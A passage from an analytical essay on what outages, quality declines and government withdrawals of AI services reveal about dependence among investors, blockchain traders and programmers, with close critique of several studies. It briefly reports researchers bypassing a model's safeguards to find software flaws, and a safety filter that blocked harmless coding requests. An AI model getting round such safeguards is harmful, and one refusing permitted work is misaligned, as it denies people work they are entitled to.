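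A study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou comes closer to observing ChatGPT's influence, because it measures whether people bought or sold. Koziatek (2025) reports in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* that the researchers had ChatGPT judge the tone of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Retail investors' trades began to follow these judgments almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. Martin says this alignment "almost went away" during outages. A general lull in trading could not easily produce this change, since it would reduce the number of trades without changing their direction.

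ChatGPT's judgments also predicted later returns better than FinBERT, an AI tool that many institutions use. Investors who followed them could therefore have been both acting more alike and becoming better informed. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models both effects. When few investors use AI, the gain in information dominates. As more adopt it, their shared errors grow, and beyond some point prices get worse.

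The same paper finds that prices took longer to absorb information during ChatGPT outages. It also finds that the benefit to the companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked in mid-October 2023, about 10.5 months after its launch. All eight outages studied by Cheng and colleagues came before this peak, as did 14 of the 21 studied by Xiaoxue He. If the model is right, signs of overreaction should be concentrated in He's other seven outages. This would be simple to check, although seven is a very small sample.

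The effect may also depend on who uses the tool, in which case an average over all investors could hide differences between groups. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two online investor forums. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, the sentiment of AI-assisted posts predicted returns, and AI use was associated with more informative retail trading and lower spreads. On WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and preceded higher trading volume and volatility.

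*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that bid-ask spreads widened in Italy during its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, whereas they narrowed during the outages.

None of these studies has data linking investors' trading accounts to their use of ChatGPT, which researchers would need to settle the matter. With such data, they could separate past news that ChatGPT had interpreted correctly from news it had got wrong. If an outage mainly removed trades based on correct answers, and prices then took longer to reach their eventual level, ChatGPT had been making prices more informative. If prices overshot less during outages even when ChatGPT would have been right about the direction, it had been causing overreaction.

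### When investors share an adviser

Xiaoxue He's interpretation may be wrong for 2023 and still describe a real danger. It draws on work from 1991 by the economists Charles Lee, Andrei Shleifer and Richard Thaler, who argued that investors' mistakes matter much less when they are independent. Suppose that 10,000 investors each misjudge the value of a share by a typical amount of $10. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only 10 cents, because the errors mostly cancel. In general, the typical error of the average is

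σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is each investor's typical error, n is the number of investors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, the average is wrong by about $3.16, and adding more investors hardly reduces it.

This dependence is collective. Each investor may manage well without ChatGPT, and may even judge shares better with it. But the market relies on investors' errors canceling out, and fewer of those errors cancel if everyone consults the same model. Cheng told Lee that if nearly everyone used one AI tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and the few people who saw that it was wrong might not be able to correct the price.

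If ChatGPT leads investors to make the same mistakes, an outage would improve the market because their mistakes would differ again. This may be why spreads narrowed and volatility fell during outages, though the choice of comparison days could also explain those changes. Researchers who look only for harm from outages can miss this kind of dependence. A short outage would probably also understate it, since investors still hold the opinions they formed with ChatGPT earlier that day.

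Whether AI users make similar errors depends partly on whether they use the same model. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave news headlines to six leading models and found that their predictions of the effect on share prices differed substantially. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's and Google's models predicted that AMC's share price would fall the next day, while the other four predicted that it would rise.

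When the models disagreed about a share's news, the share earned lower returns over the rest of the week. The usual explanation is that optimists buy such shares while pessimists find it hard to bet against them, so the price starts too high. This pattern was 67 percent weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors' opinions had partly followed the models' disagreements. Here AI was a source of disagreement, whereas Xiaoxue He reports that disagreement among investors rose when ChatGPT went down. But Xiaoxue He's study measures disagreement indirectly, through trading volume. One of its measures subtracts the whole market's rate of trading from retail investors' rate in a given share, so it can rise because other investors reduced their trading more than retail investors did.

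Acting alike isn't always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulated market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the proportion of AI traders grew, the price stayed closer to the share's true value, with all three model families tested. But random traders are easy to improve on, and a harder comparison would be with people who analyze the news separately and reach different conclusions.

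### What investors lost, and what they could still do

The fall in trading shows that some investors used ChatGPT in making decisions, but not that they had lost any skill. In February 2023, ChatGPT was less than three months old, so anyone who had traded shares the previous autumn had done so without it. The studies also have no baseline for how particular investors traded without ChatGPT.

Old habits may even have survived. Retail investors tend to buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen, which helps the market because they take the other side of other people's trades. He found that this tendency, measured against overnight price changes, was nearly six times as strong during outages as on comparison days, so investors seem to have returned to it within hours. But the evidence is thin, because their response to price movements from earlier days did not change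 significantly.

The fall in trading volume doesn't show that investors were harmed. A purchase postponed until the next morning counts as lost volume but may cost the buyer nothing, and an investor who skips a bad trade avoids a loss. Hedge funds probably had the most to lose. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk, while other investment companies gained no significant benefit. The eight outages of 2023 lasted about 16 hours in total, or two and a half trading days. A hedge fund that lost its whole advantage for that time would have given up 0.02 to 0.04 percent of its portfolio, assuming the advantage was spread evenly over the year. The loss could be greater if an outage fell on a day with important news.

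Cheng told Lee that large institutions also usually have several AI tools to fall back on, which makes fears of a market shutdown from a single outage "unwarranted". In February 2023 there were fewer alternatives, because neither Claude nor Google's chatbot had been released to the public. As more became available, outages increasingly showed the effect of losing only ChatGPT, so the earliest ones come closest to showing what happens when investors lose AI altogether.

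Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic have assembled data that can separate these two situations. They study how share prices respond to news during outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and they distinguish severe failures of one provider from simultaneous failures of several (LeCompte, 2026, *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*). If prices absorb news normally when one provider fails but more slowly when several do, investors are probably switching between providers.

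## Outages of AI coding services and the release of new software

A public blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions that anyone can read, shows trades and some of the work behind them, while stock-market records show only the trades. Traders who automate a strategy on a blockchain usually publish a program there that makes the trades. Wu compared AI outages with blockchain records to find out whether an outage delays new trading programs, stops existing ones, or does both.

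### Building software and running it

Wu's main data come from Ethereum, a blockchain that stores programs as well as payments. The traders use three strategies. Arbitrage programs buy a digital coin where it is cheap and sell it where it costs more, in one transaction. Sandwich programs buy just ahead of someone else's pending order and sell just after it, profiting from the price change the order causes. Liquidation programs find loans whose collateral has lost too much value, repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount.

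An operator writes and tests a program on an ordinary computer, perhaps with an AI coding service, and then releases it on Ethereum, where it trades automatically. Ethereum records the release and each later trade in separate, dated entries, each tied to an address, which works like an account number. Wu could therefore follow both releases and trading for 8,997 addresses from January 2025 to October 2026.

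Organizations outside finance can also depend on AI in building or in running. A company depends on AI in building if it can't adequately write or change its software without the service, and in running if its finished software, or the staff who use it, can't adequately do the daily work without the service. The customer-support assistant was a tool for running, because workers used it in each chat. The failure of a tool for running hurts the day's output immediately, while the failure of a tool for building delays the next version of the software but leaves existing software working.

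### New trading programs after an eight-hour outage

Wu estimated how the number of addresses releasing a new trading program changes with hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic:

E(Yₜ) = exp(α + β₀Hₜ + β₁Hₜ₋₁ + β₂Hₜ₋₂ + β₃Hₜ₋₃ + weekday + month)

Yₜ is the number of addresses releasing a program on day t, and E(Yₜ) is its expected value. Hₜ is the number of disrupted hours that day, and the next three terms cover disruptions one, two and three days earlier. The last two terms allow for regular differences between weekdays and between months. For an eight-hour disruption, the rate ratio k days later is exp(8βₖ).

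| Day | Addresses releasing a trading program, relative to normal | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

The model assumes that each extra hour of disruption lowers the expected number by the same percentage, about 5 percent on the day of the disruption. A four-hour disruption would then give a ratio of 0.82. Most disruptions in the registry were much shorter than eight hours, so the figures in the table are partly extrapolated from shorter ones.

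According to Wu, the second dip occurs because an outage during final testing delays programs due that day, while an outage during coding delays programs due a day or two later. This is plausible, but the intervals are too wide to show that the second day was worse than the first.

The four ratios roughly indicate how much work operators delayed and how much they may have lost. If a normal day's activity counts as 1, activity fell short by a total of 0.85 over the first three days and was 0.23 above normal on the fourth. Operators had therefore made up about a quarter of the shortfall by the third day after the outage. Over the four days, activity was about 15 percent below normal.

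The model follows releases for only three days after an outage, so some of the missing 15 percent may have come out later. But the rebound is uncertain, since the interval for the third day includes 1. The interval for the four-day total runs from a fall of 0.1 percent to a fall of 31 percent. A late program can still cost its operator money, because rivals can take the trades it would have made in the meantime.

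### Other programs and live trading

A slowdown across Ethereum on outage days, such as one caused by high transaction fees, should have reduced releases of every kind of program. Wu found no clear drop in the total number of lasting programs that the same operators released, more than nine tenths of which have nothing to do with trading. The ratio was 0.94 on the day of an outage, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.05, and releases fell by only 2 percent over four days.

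This makes a general slowdown unlikely, but it doesn't explain why an outage would delay only trading programs if operators use AI to write their software. Most of the other programs may be routine. They include digital tokens, small helper programs and tests, which an operator can often make by changing a few settings in an old program. Wu's data don't show how much new code each program needed.

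Live trading barely changed across outages at all the model companies, with a rate ratio of 0.99 (interval 0.96 to 1.02) for arbitrage on Ethereum. The narrow interval makes this much stronger evidence than the result for new programs. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful trading program responds within milliseconds. A request to a cloud language model takes several seconds, which is too slow to be used in that response.

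These traders appear to use AI to build their programs but not to run them. This does not show that they depend on AI, because a two-day delay may be acceptable to most of them. The delay would matter more to an operator who finds a fault in a live program during an outage and needs to replace the program that afternoon.

If a company's product calls a language model while customers are using it, and the company writes its code with an agent from the same provider, one outage can take away both the product and the usual means of programming a workaround. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API all had elevated error rates on 25 July 2026, in the company's fourth incident in four days.

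### How firm the evidence is

Operators released only 2,709 new trading programs on Ethereum in the 15,600 hours that Wu studied, or about one every six hours, so many outages and comparison periods contain no releases. When Wu compared outages directly with the same hours on nearby days, the ratio was 0.83, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.30, which is consistent with a fall of nearly half or with no fall.

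The estimated fall on the day of an outage is also suspiciously large. Eight hours is a third of a day, so if operators released programs evenly around the clock, the ratio would fall to 0.67 only if all releases stopped for eight hours and nobody caught up before midnight. But operators who use another company's service, or no AI at all, should have been able to continue. The estimate is easier to believe if outages tend to happen when most operators are working, or if interrupted programmers give up for the day.

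Wu repeated the analysis on Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum, and separated OpenAI outages from outages at all the model companies. The results are less consistent than Wu's summary suggests. The table gives percentage changes from the usual rate, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | During outages at any model company | During OpenAI outages | Two days after an eight-hour OpenAI or Anthropic outage |
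|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum: new trading programs | −4% (−33 to +38) | −32% (−52 to −6) | −34% (−49 to −14) |
| Base: new trading programs | 0% (−8 to +9) | −3% (−17 to +13) | −11% (−22 to 0) |
| Base: programs of any kind released directly by operators | −6% (−18 to +9) | −24% (−41 to −1) | +4% (−9 to +19) |
| Base: arbitrage trades | 0% (−3 to +2) | −5% (−9 to −1) | 0% (−3 to +4) |

Neither network shows a clear effect when all the model companies are combined. This could be because the combined figures include companies that few of these operators use. The results for OpenAI's outages also differ between the networks. On Ethereum, operators released fewer trading programs but about as many programs of all kinds as usual. On Base, they released fewer programs of all kinds, while releases of trading programs stayed about the same. Live trading on Base also fell by 5 percent, though Wu describes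 it as unchanged.

Wu's table comparing the two networks has 18 ratios for new software. Seven have intervals that exclude 1, and all seven ratios are below 1. Chance alone should produce about one such interval, so it is unlikely to explain all seven, but several of these ratios are based on nearly the same releases. Wu's four alternative ways of identifying trading operators, which give ratios between 0.62 and 0.73 on the day of an outage, also overlap.

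The sharp fall in liquidations is the most awkward result, because liquidations are part of running programs rather than releasing new ones. Up to late April 2026, the liquidators that Wu tracked carried out 329 liquidations during outages, compared with about 1,303 expected from nearby days. Adding later outages raises the ratio of actual to expected liquidations from 0.25 to 0.51, and the interval then includes 1. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have missed the bursts. Wu suggests checking this against the price records that trigger liquidations. If timing alone can produce such a large false effect, it could also have distorted the estimates for new programs.

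The blockchain doesn't record who uses which AI service or who switches when one fails. It also can't show whether operators have lost any skill. The number of addresses making arbitrage trades rose from 914 in the last quarter of 2024 to 3,749 in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the newcomers may never have written a trading program without AI, in which case they had no unaided skill to lose.

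There is strong evidence that finished programs keep trading during an outage. Outages plausibly delay some new programs, but the one-third figure is too uncertain to apply to other kinds of software.

### What programmers did when Claude failed

Programmers described how they reacted to a series of Claude outages in February and March 2026. These accounts often come from people who chose to post online, and none measures output. Fortune (2026) reported in February that many engineers said they had stopped writing code themselves and only directed the AI.

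During a Claude outage on 24 February, the startup founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90 percent, and added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* also describes users who compared Claude to electricity and said they couldn't proceed without it.

Claude failed again on Monday, 2 March. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC and a fix at 15:25, but by 16:50 it was investigating new errors in its Opus 4.6 model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). More failures followed on Tuesday. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, an extract from a Business Insider article, quotes a software engineer at Meta who switched to non-coding tasks because he thought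 coding by hand might be slower. He said of his coding ability that "it might not be that the muscle is lost".

The engineer apparently could have written code but chose to do other work first, so a drop in his code output that day would be weak evidence of how skilled he is. Programmers who carried on by hand had less reason to post about it, so fewer people probably stopped than the online reaction suggests.

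Some outages left people who were already logged in unaffected. On 11 March, a database fault blocked new sign-ins to Claude Code for almost three hours while the API kept working, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). However, outages may be concentrated in busy hours. After a failure in September 2025, a user quoted by Slashdot complained that Claude started to fail almost every other day when the American working day began.

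Nobody seems to have published a study of commits (saved changes to a program's code) or pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared project) during AI outages. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes several natural experiments with programmers, but they use other events, such as the launch of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The closest evidence comes from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that programmers' output fell during the ban.

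Large companies already have the data for a better study. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed the pull requests and Copilot use of 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. They compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light use, adjusting for the time spent coding. They did not study outages, but a researcher with similar records could compare heavy and light users before, during and after each outage. Knowing who used the tool would largely solve the problem of dilution. The researcher would need daily or hourly counts, since a three-hour outage takes up less than a tenth of a 40-hour week.

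### When the tool gets worse without failing

For much of March and April 2026, Claude Code stayed available but performed worse. Unlike in an outage, when users know they need a fallback, they had to work out for themselves whether the tool had changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Users most exposed |
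|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so the model thought for less time before answering | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default setting |
| A bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Users of three recent Claude models |

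Anthropic says that a message inside Claude Code explained the first change, and that most users kept the lower setting even after further notices. Some of them may not have noticed a difference, or may have preferred faster answers. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other users complained that Anthropic had not made the change clear.

Users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after the first change, and Anthropic started investigating in early March. At first its staff couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and they couldn't reproduce the problems in their own use of the tool or in tests, partly because some employees used a different version from the public one. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

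The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo's analysis found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but now began editing almost at once and made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that one of the changes Laurenzo had identified only hid the model's reasoning and did not reduce it. Both may have been partly right. Laurenzo dated the decline from late February, before the first fault that Anthropic acknowledged, but some of the later complaints had real causes.

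To judge how well users detect a decline, researchers would also need to know how often users complain when nothing has changed. One user quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, called the tool barely usable over the "past couple of days", although Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April. That complaint could be a false alarm or a sign of a fourth fault. To investigate, Anthropic could compare complaints during each fault with complaints from 11 to 15 April, when none of the three was active. Customers who used the API directly would be a useful comparison group because the faults did not affect them.

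An individual programmer would struggle to detect a small decline. When Anthropic tested the instruction to write less on a broader set of tasks, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. Suppose the share of a programmer's tasks that a tool completes falls from 80 to 77 percent. If the tasks are independent, the programmer would need about 1,500 tasks before the change and 1,500 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A fall from 80 to 60 percent would require only about 40 before and 40 after.

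A small average decline can also include a large decline for some users. Programmers who finished each session in one sitting avoided the bug that discarded earlier reasoning. But Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, reported having 11 old sessions open when the explanation appeared and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure and Anthropic's 3 percent come from different tasks and measures, so we cannot tell from either how much the typical user lost.

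Users who can't judge the output are in a worse position than they would be in an outage, because nothing prompts them to stop using the tool. Kennedy warned that inexperienced programmers would miss the flaws and put serious defects into finished software. Even experienced users may blame themselves. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, said the problems could make people question the quality of their own work. An organization may have skilled staff and a rival service ready but not benefit from them, because it keeps using a tool that has become worse.

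Fluent answers can make the decline harder to see. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, in conversations of 100 turns. Its accuracy fell from 61 percent in the first five turns to 8 percent in the last 20, but the coherence score for its answers fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and their stability score rose. None of the warning signals in the study passed the researchers' tests for detecting a decline early. Claude Code failed in a different way, but the study shows why users can't rely on answers looking worse when they become less accurate.

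Hidden declines in quality also complicate the study of outages. If Claude Code was already performing badly in March 2026, an afternoon without it would have slowed programmers less than the same outage in January. Comparing the outage with nearby days would then understate how much programmers normally gained from the tool, because it was impaired on those days too.

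## Government-ordered withdrawals in Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

A government order can remove an AI service for weeks, giving people time to adapt or get around the block. A loss that lasts into the fourth week is therefore better evidence of dependence than a drop on the first afternoon. But holidays and product launches are more likely to distort the comparison over a longer period.

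Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023. In 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models but not its others.

| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn product | ChatGPT | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| Time since release | Four months | Three days |
| Length of withdrawal | Four weeks | 19 days |
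| Who lost access | People in Italy | All customers, worldwide |
| What remained | GitHub Copilot, but few rival chatbots | Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals |
| Evasion | Possible, by appearing to be abroad | Not possible |

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for gathering personal data on such a scale to train its models. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was inaccessible in Italy from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands. The authority's order was unrelated to how busy Italian programmers were, so its timing suits a natural experiment better than that of an outage caused by heavy demand.

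The block did not affect GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that at the time only completed code as the programmer typed. Few rival chatbots were available. *Beyond Code* notes that Google's chatbot did not reach Europe until July 2023, and Claude not until May 2024.

### From a 50 percent fall to no overall fall

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released while the block was still in force, compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France. It reported that the Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

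The 50 percent figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer offers for download, and only GitHub users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. Their chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4 percent. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall, and users who listed no organization showed no clear change on any measure.

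About 960 of the Italian users listed an organization. At the average rate, they would have made about 46 releases over the two days, counting at most one per person per day, so the headline result is a shortfall of roughly 23 releases. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 9 to 91 percent. With so few releases, only a fall of more than about 40 percent could have been statistically significant. If the true fall had been 10 percent, the study would have either found no significant fall or reported one at least four times as large as the true one.

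Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which changed almost every part of the design.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | More than 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Days compared | Two before and two after | Four before and four after |
| Main outcomes | Releases | Any productive action that day, issues closed, proposed changes accepted |
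| Users split by | Whether they listed an organization | Whether they joined GitHub before 2017 |
| Main result | Releases down by about half among users with an organization | No overall fall in output; gains for less experienced users |

In the new data, experienced users were about as likely as before to do productive work on a given day. Their chance of closing an issue (a reported fault or request) fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0 percent. That is a large relative fall, but after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, it could be due to chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe it as a loss on routine tasks, but experienced users showed no significant change on issues that projects had labeled as easy. When the researchers compared only people working on the same projects, experienced users' output fell by about a fifth. So the finding of no systematic fall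 depends partly on which work they counted.

Less experienced users were about 8 percent more likely to do productive work on a given day, and their score for accepted changes rose by almost half. The second result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the first is borderline at best. The suggested explanation is that ChatGPT misled beginners. In an earlier test that the paper cites, 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

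Another possibility is that beginners worked more. They were active on GitHub in 16 percent more hours than before, relative to users in the other countries, although according to the paper, changes in working hours do not explain its results. Because the hours and the output are measured from the same recorded actions, the hours can't show whether beginners actually worked more. The score for accepted changes is also an imperfect measure of quality. It apparently counts a day without a proposed change as zero, so it can rise when people get more changes accepted, even if the share accepted stays the same.

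So much changed between the papers that nobody can say which change removed the 50 percent fall. The results are also closer than their summaries suggest, because total activity had not fallen in the first paper either. Early estimates of this kind often rest on a rare event in one subgroup over a few days, so it helps to know how many events were missing before repeating the percentage.

### The following weeks

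*Beyond Code* followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. It measured productivity as the number of new projects, commits and pull requests. Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, with an interval of about 2 to 10 percent.

If people were adapting, the productivity loss should have shrunk from week to week. Compared with the last week before the ban, productivity was down 8 percent in the first week, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. The first three weeks look like adaptation, but the fourth doesn't. The fourth week included Italy's public holiday on Tuesday 25 April, and the study adjusts for official holidays but not for people who also took the Monday off. Each weekly figure is uncertain by about seven or eight percentage points,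 too much to establish any pattern.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. Italian productivity had already fallen by about 6 percent relative to the other countries over the eight weeks before the ban. None of those weekly differences is statistically significant, but the decline is as large as the effect the study reports. The fall after the ban is about 4 percent when measured against only the last four weeks before it.

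Novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, lost 15.2 percent, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky found the opposite. *Beyond Code* criticizes their four-day window as too short, but its largest weekly fall came in the first week, so the window can't be the main reason for the difference. The studies also define beginners differently. *Beyond Code* counts every commit, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether someone did anything that day, so a beginner could work on more days and still produce less. *Beyond Code* deserves more weight because it has a much longer baseline, but the effect on beginners is still unsettled.

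Novices remained 8.5 percent below their earlier level in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, though this result is only marginally significant. They had the tool again, so its absence can't explain the shortfall. Some may have abandoned projects during the ban. Without a baseline for their unaided work, nobody can tell whether skill loss contributed.

The study also found that people took up programming languages they had never used before 8.4 percent less often during the ban, again with marginal significance, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping some people to learn. Knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code and joining discussions, did not change during the ban but afterwards rose to 9.6 percent above its earlier level. *Beyond Code* attributes the rise to regained access, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so getting it back doesn't explain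 why they shared more than they had then. It wasn't a rebound either, because sharing had not dropped during the ban.

Even a fall of 6.4 percent is small compared with the gains of 20 to 60 percent that *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports from controlled trials. The paper attributes the generally lower figures in natural experiments to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Much of the gap could also arise because the Italian figure is an average that includes programmers who weren't using ChatGPT. If one in four had been using it, a 6.4 percent fall across the whole group would mean a fall of about 26 percent among users.

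### How Italians got round the block

OpenAI blocked visitors who appeared to be in Italy, so Italians could regain access by appearing to be elsewhere. A virtual private network (VPN) allows this by sending a user's traffic through a computer in another country. The Tor network hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, and its "bridges" are unlisted entry points that are harder for websites and censors to detect.

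On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's scale, where 100 is the highest level in the period. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the rise averaged 21 points over the week and had mostly faded by the end, which is consistent with people soon finding what they needed. Use of Tor bridges rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that releases fell because developers spent those two days looking for a workaround. The timing fits that explanation, but they couldn't see whether the people who stopped releasing software were the ones searching for VPNs.

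These figures show that people tried to evade the block, but not how many succeeded. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on company devices, so some programmers could probably use ChatGPT at home but not at work.

*Beyond Code* tries to rule out evasion by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had started to use VPNs by then. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests otherwise. The paper's check for switching to Copilot is also less reassuring than it claims. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in those it did not. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction expected if some people had switched to Copilot. Using a VPN or switching to Copilot would make the measured fall smaller than the loss to someone who had no substitute.

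### Analysts and companies during the ban

Financial analysts publish earnings forecasts, so their output is easy to count. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This is a good comparison because a quiet month for a company should affect both groups.

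*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the work by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that bid-ask spreads widened most for shares with few institutional investors, few analysts and few foreign investors. Foreign investors still had ChatGPT and institutions had other sources of information, so the effect was largest where investors had the fewest alternatives.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of the same research, reports that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban. Lost work can't explain this. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about 8 percent of one year's profit, or roughly 0.5 percent of its value. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules, or something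 else may have hurt these companies, so the 8.7 percent doesn't measure how much they depended on ChatGPT that April.

### The United States withdraws two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend software against attack.

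Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order could apply to people inside the country because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

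Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Some American organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

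Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's other models. The strongest was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing faults and adding features in real software, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) recorded a problem with this fallback on 23 June that affected the chat application, the API and Claude Code. About 80 minutes passed between the first notice and the fix.

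### What programmers lost with Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the withdrawal as a natural experiment. Claude Code can record which model helped write a pull request, so Hua could identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

During those three days, 82 percent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named it. During the suspension, 75 percent named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers also kept up their pace, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

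Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. That may be right, but the merge rate is a crude measure. These developers already had about 93 percent of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, the developers themselves had merged 95 percent, so a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished. The merge rate would also be the same if a task took three hours with Opus 4.8 instead of two with Fable 5.

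The sample also has gaps, since only about 7 percent of the developers' pull requests during the suspension named Claude, and the others may have involved different AI tools or none. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Hua's estimate averages the periods before and after the suspension, so it combines two somewhat different products.

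Only 27 percent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after its return. This doesn't prove that the group hadn't missed it, because Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it and planned to charge extra after 7 July, a date it later moved to 19 July. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison (2026) judged to be in the same class.

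### Did users move to rivals?

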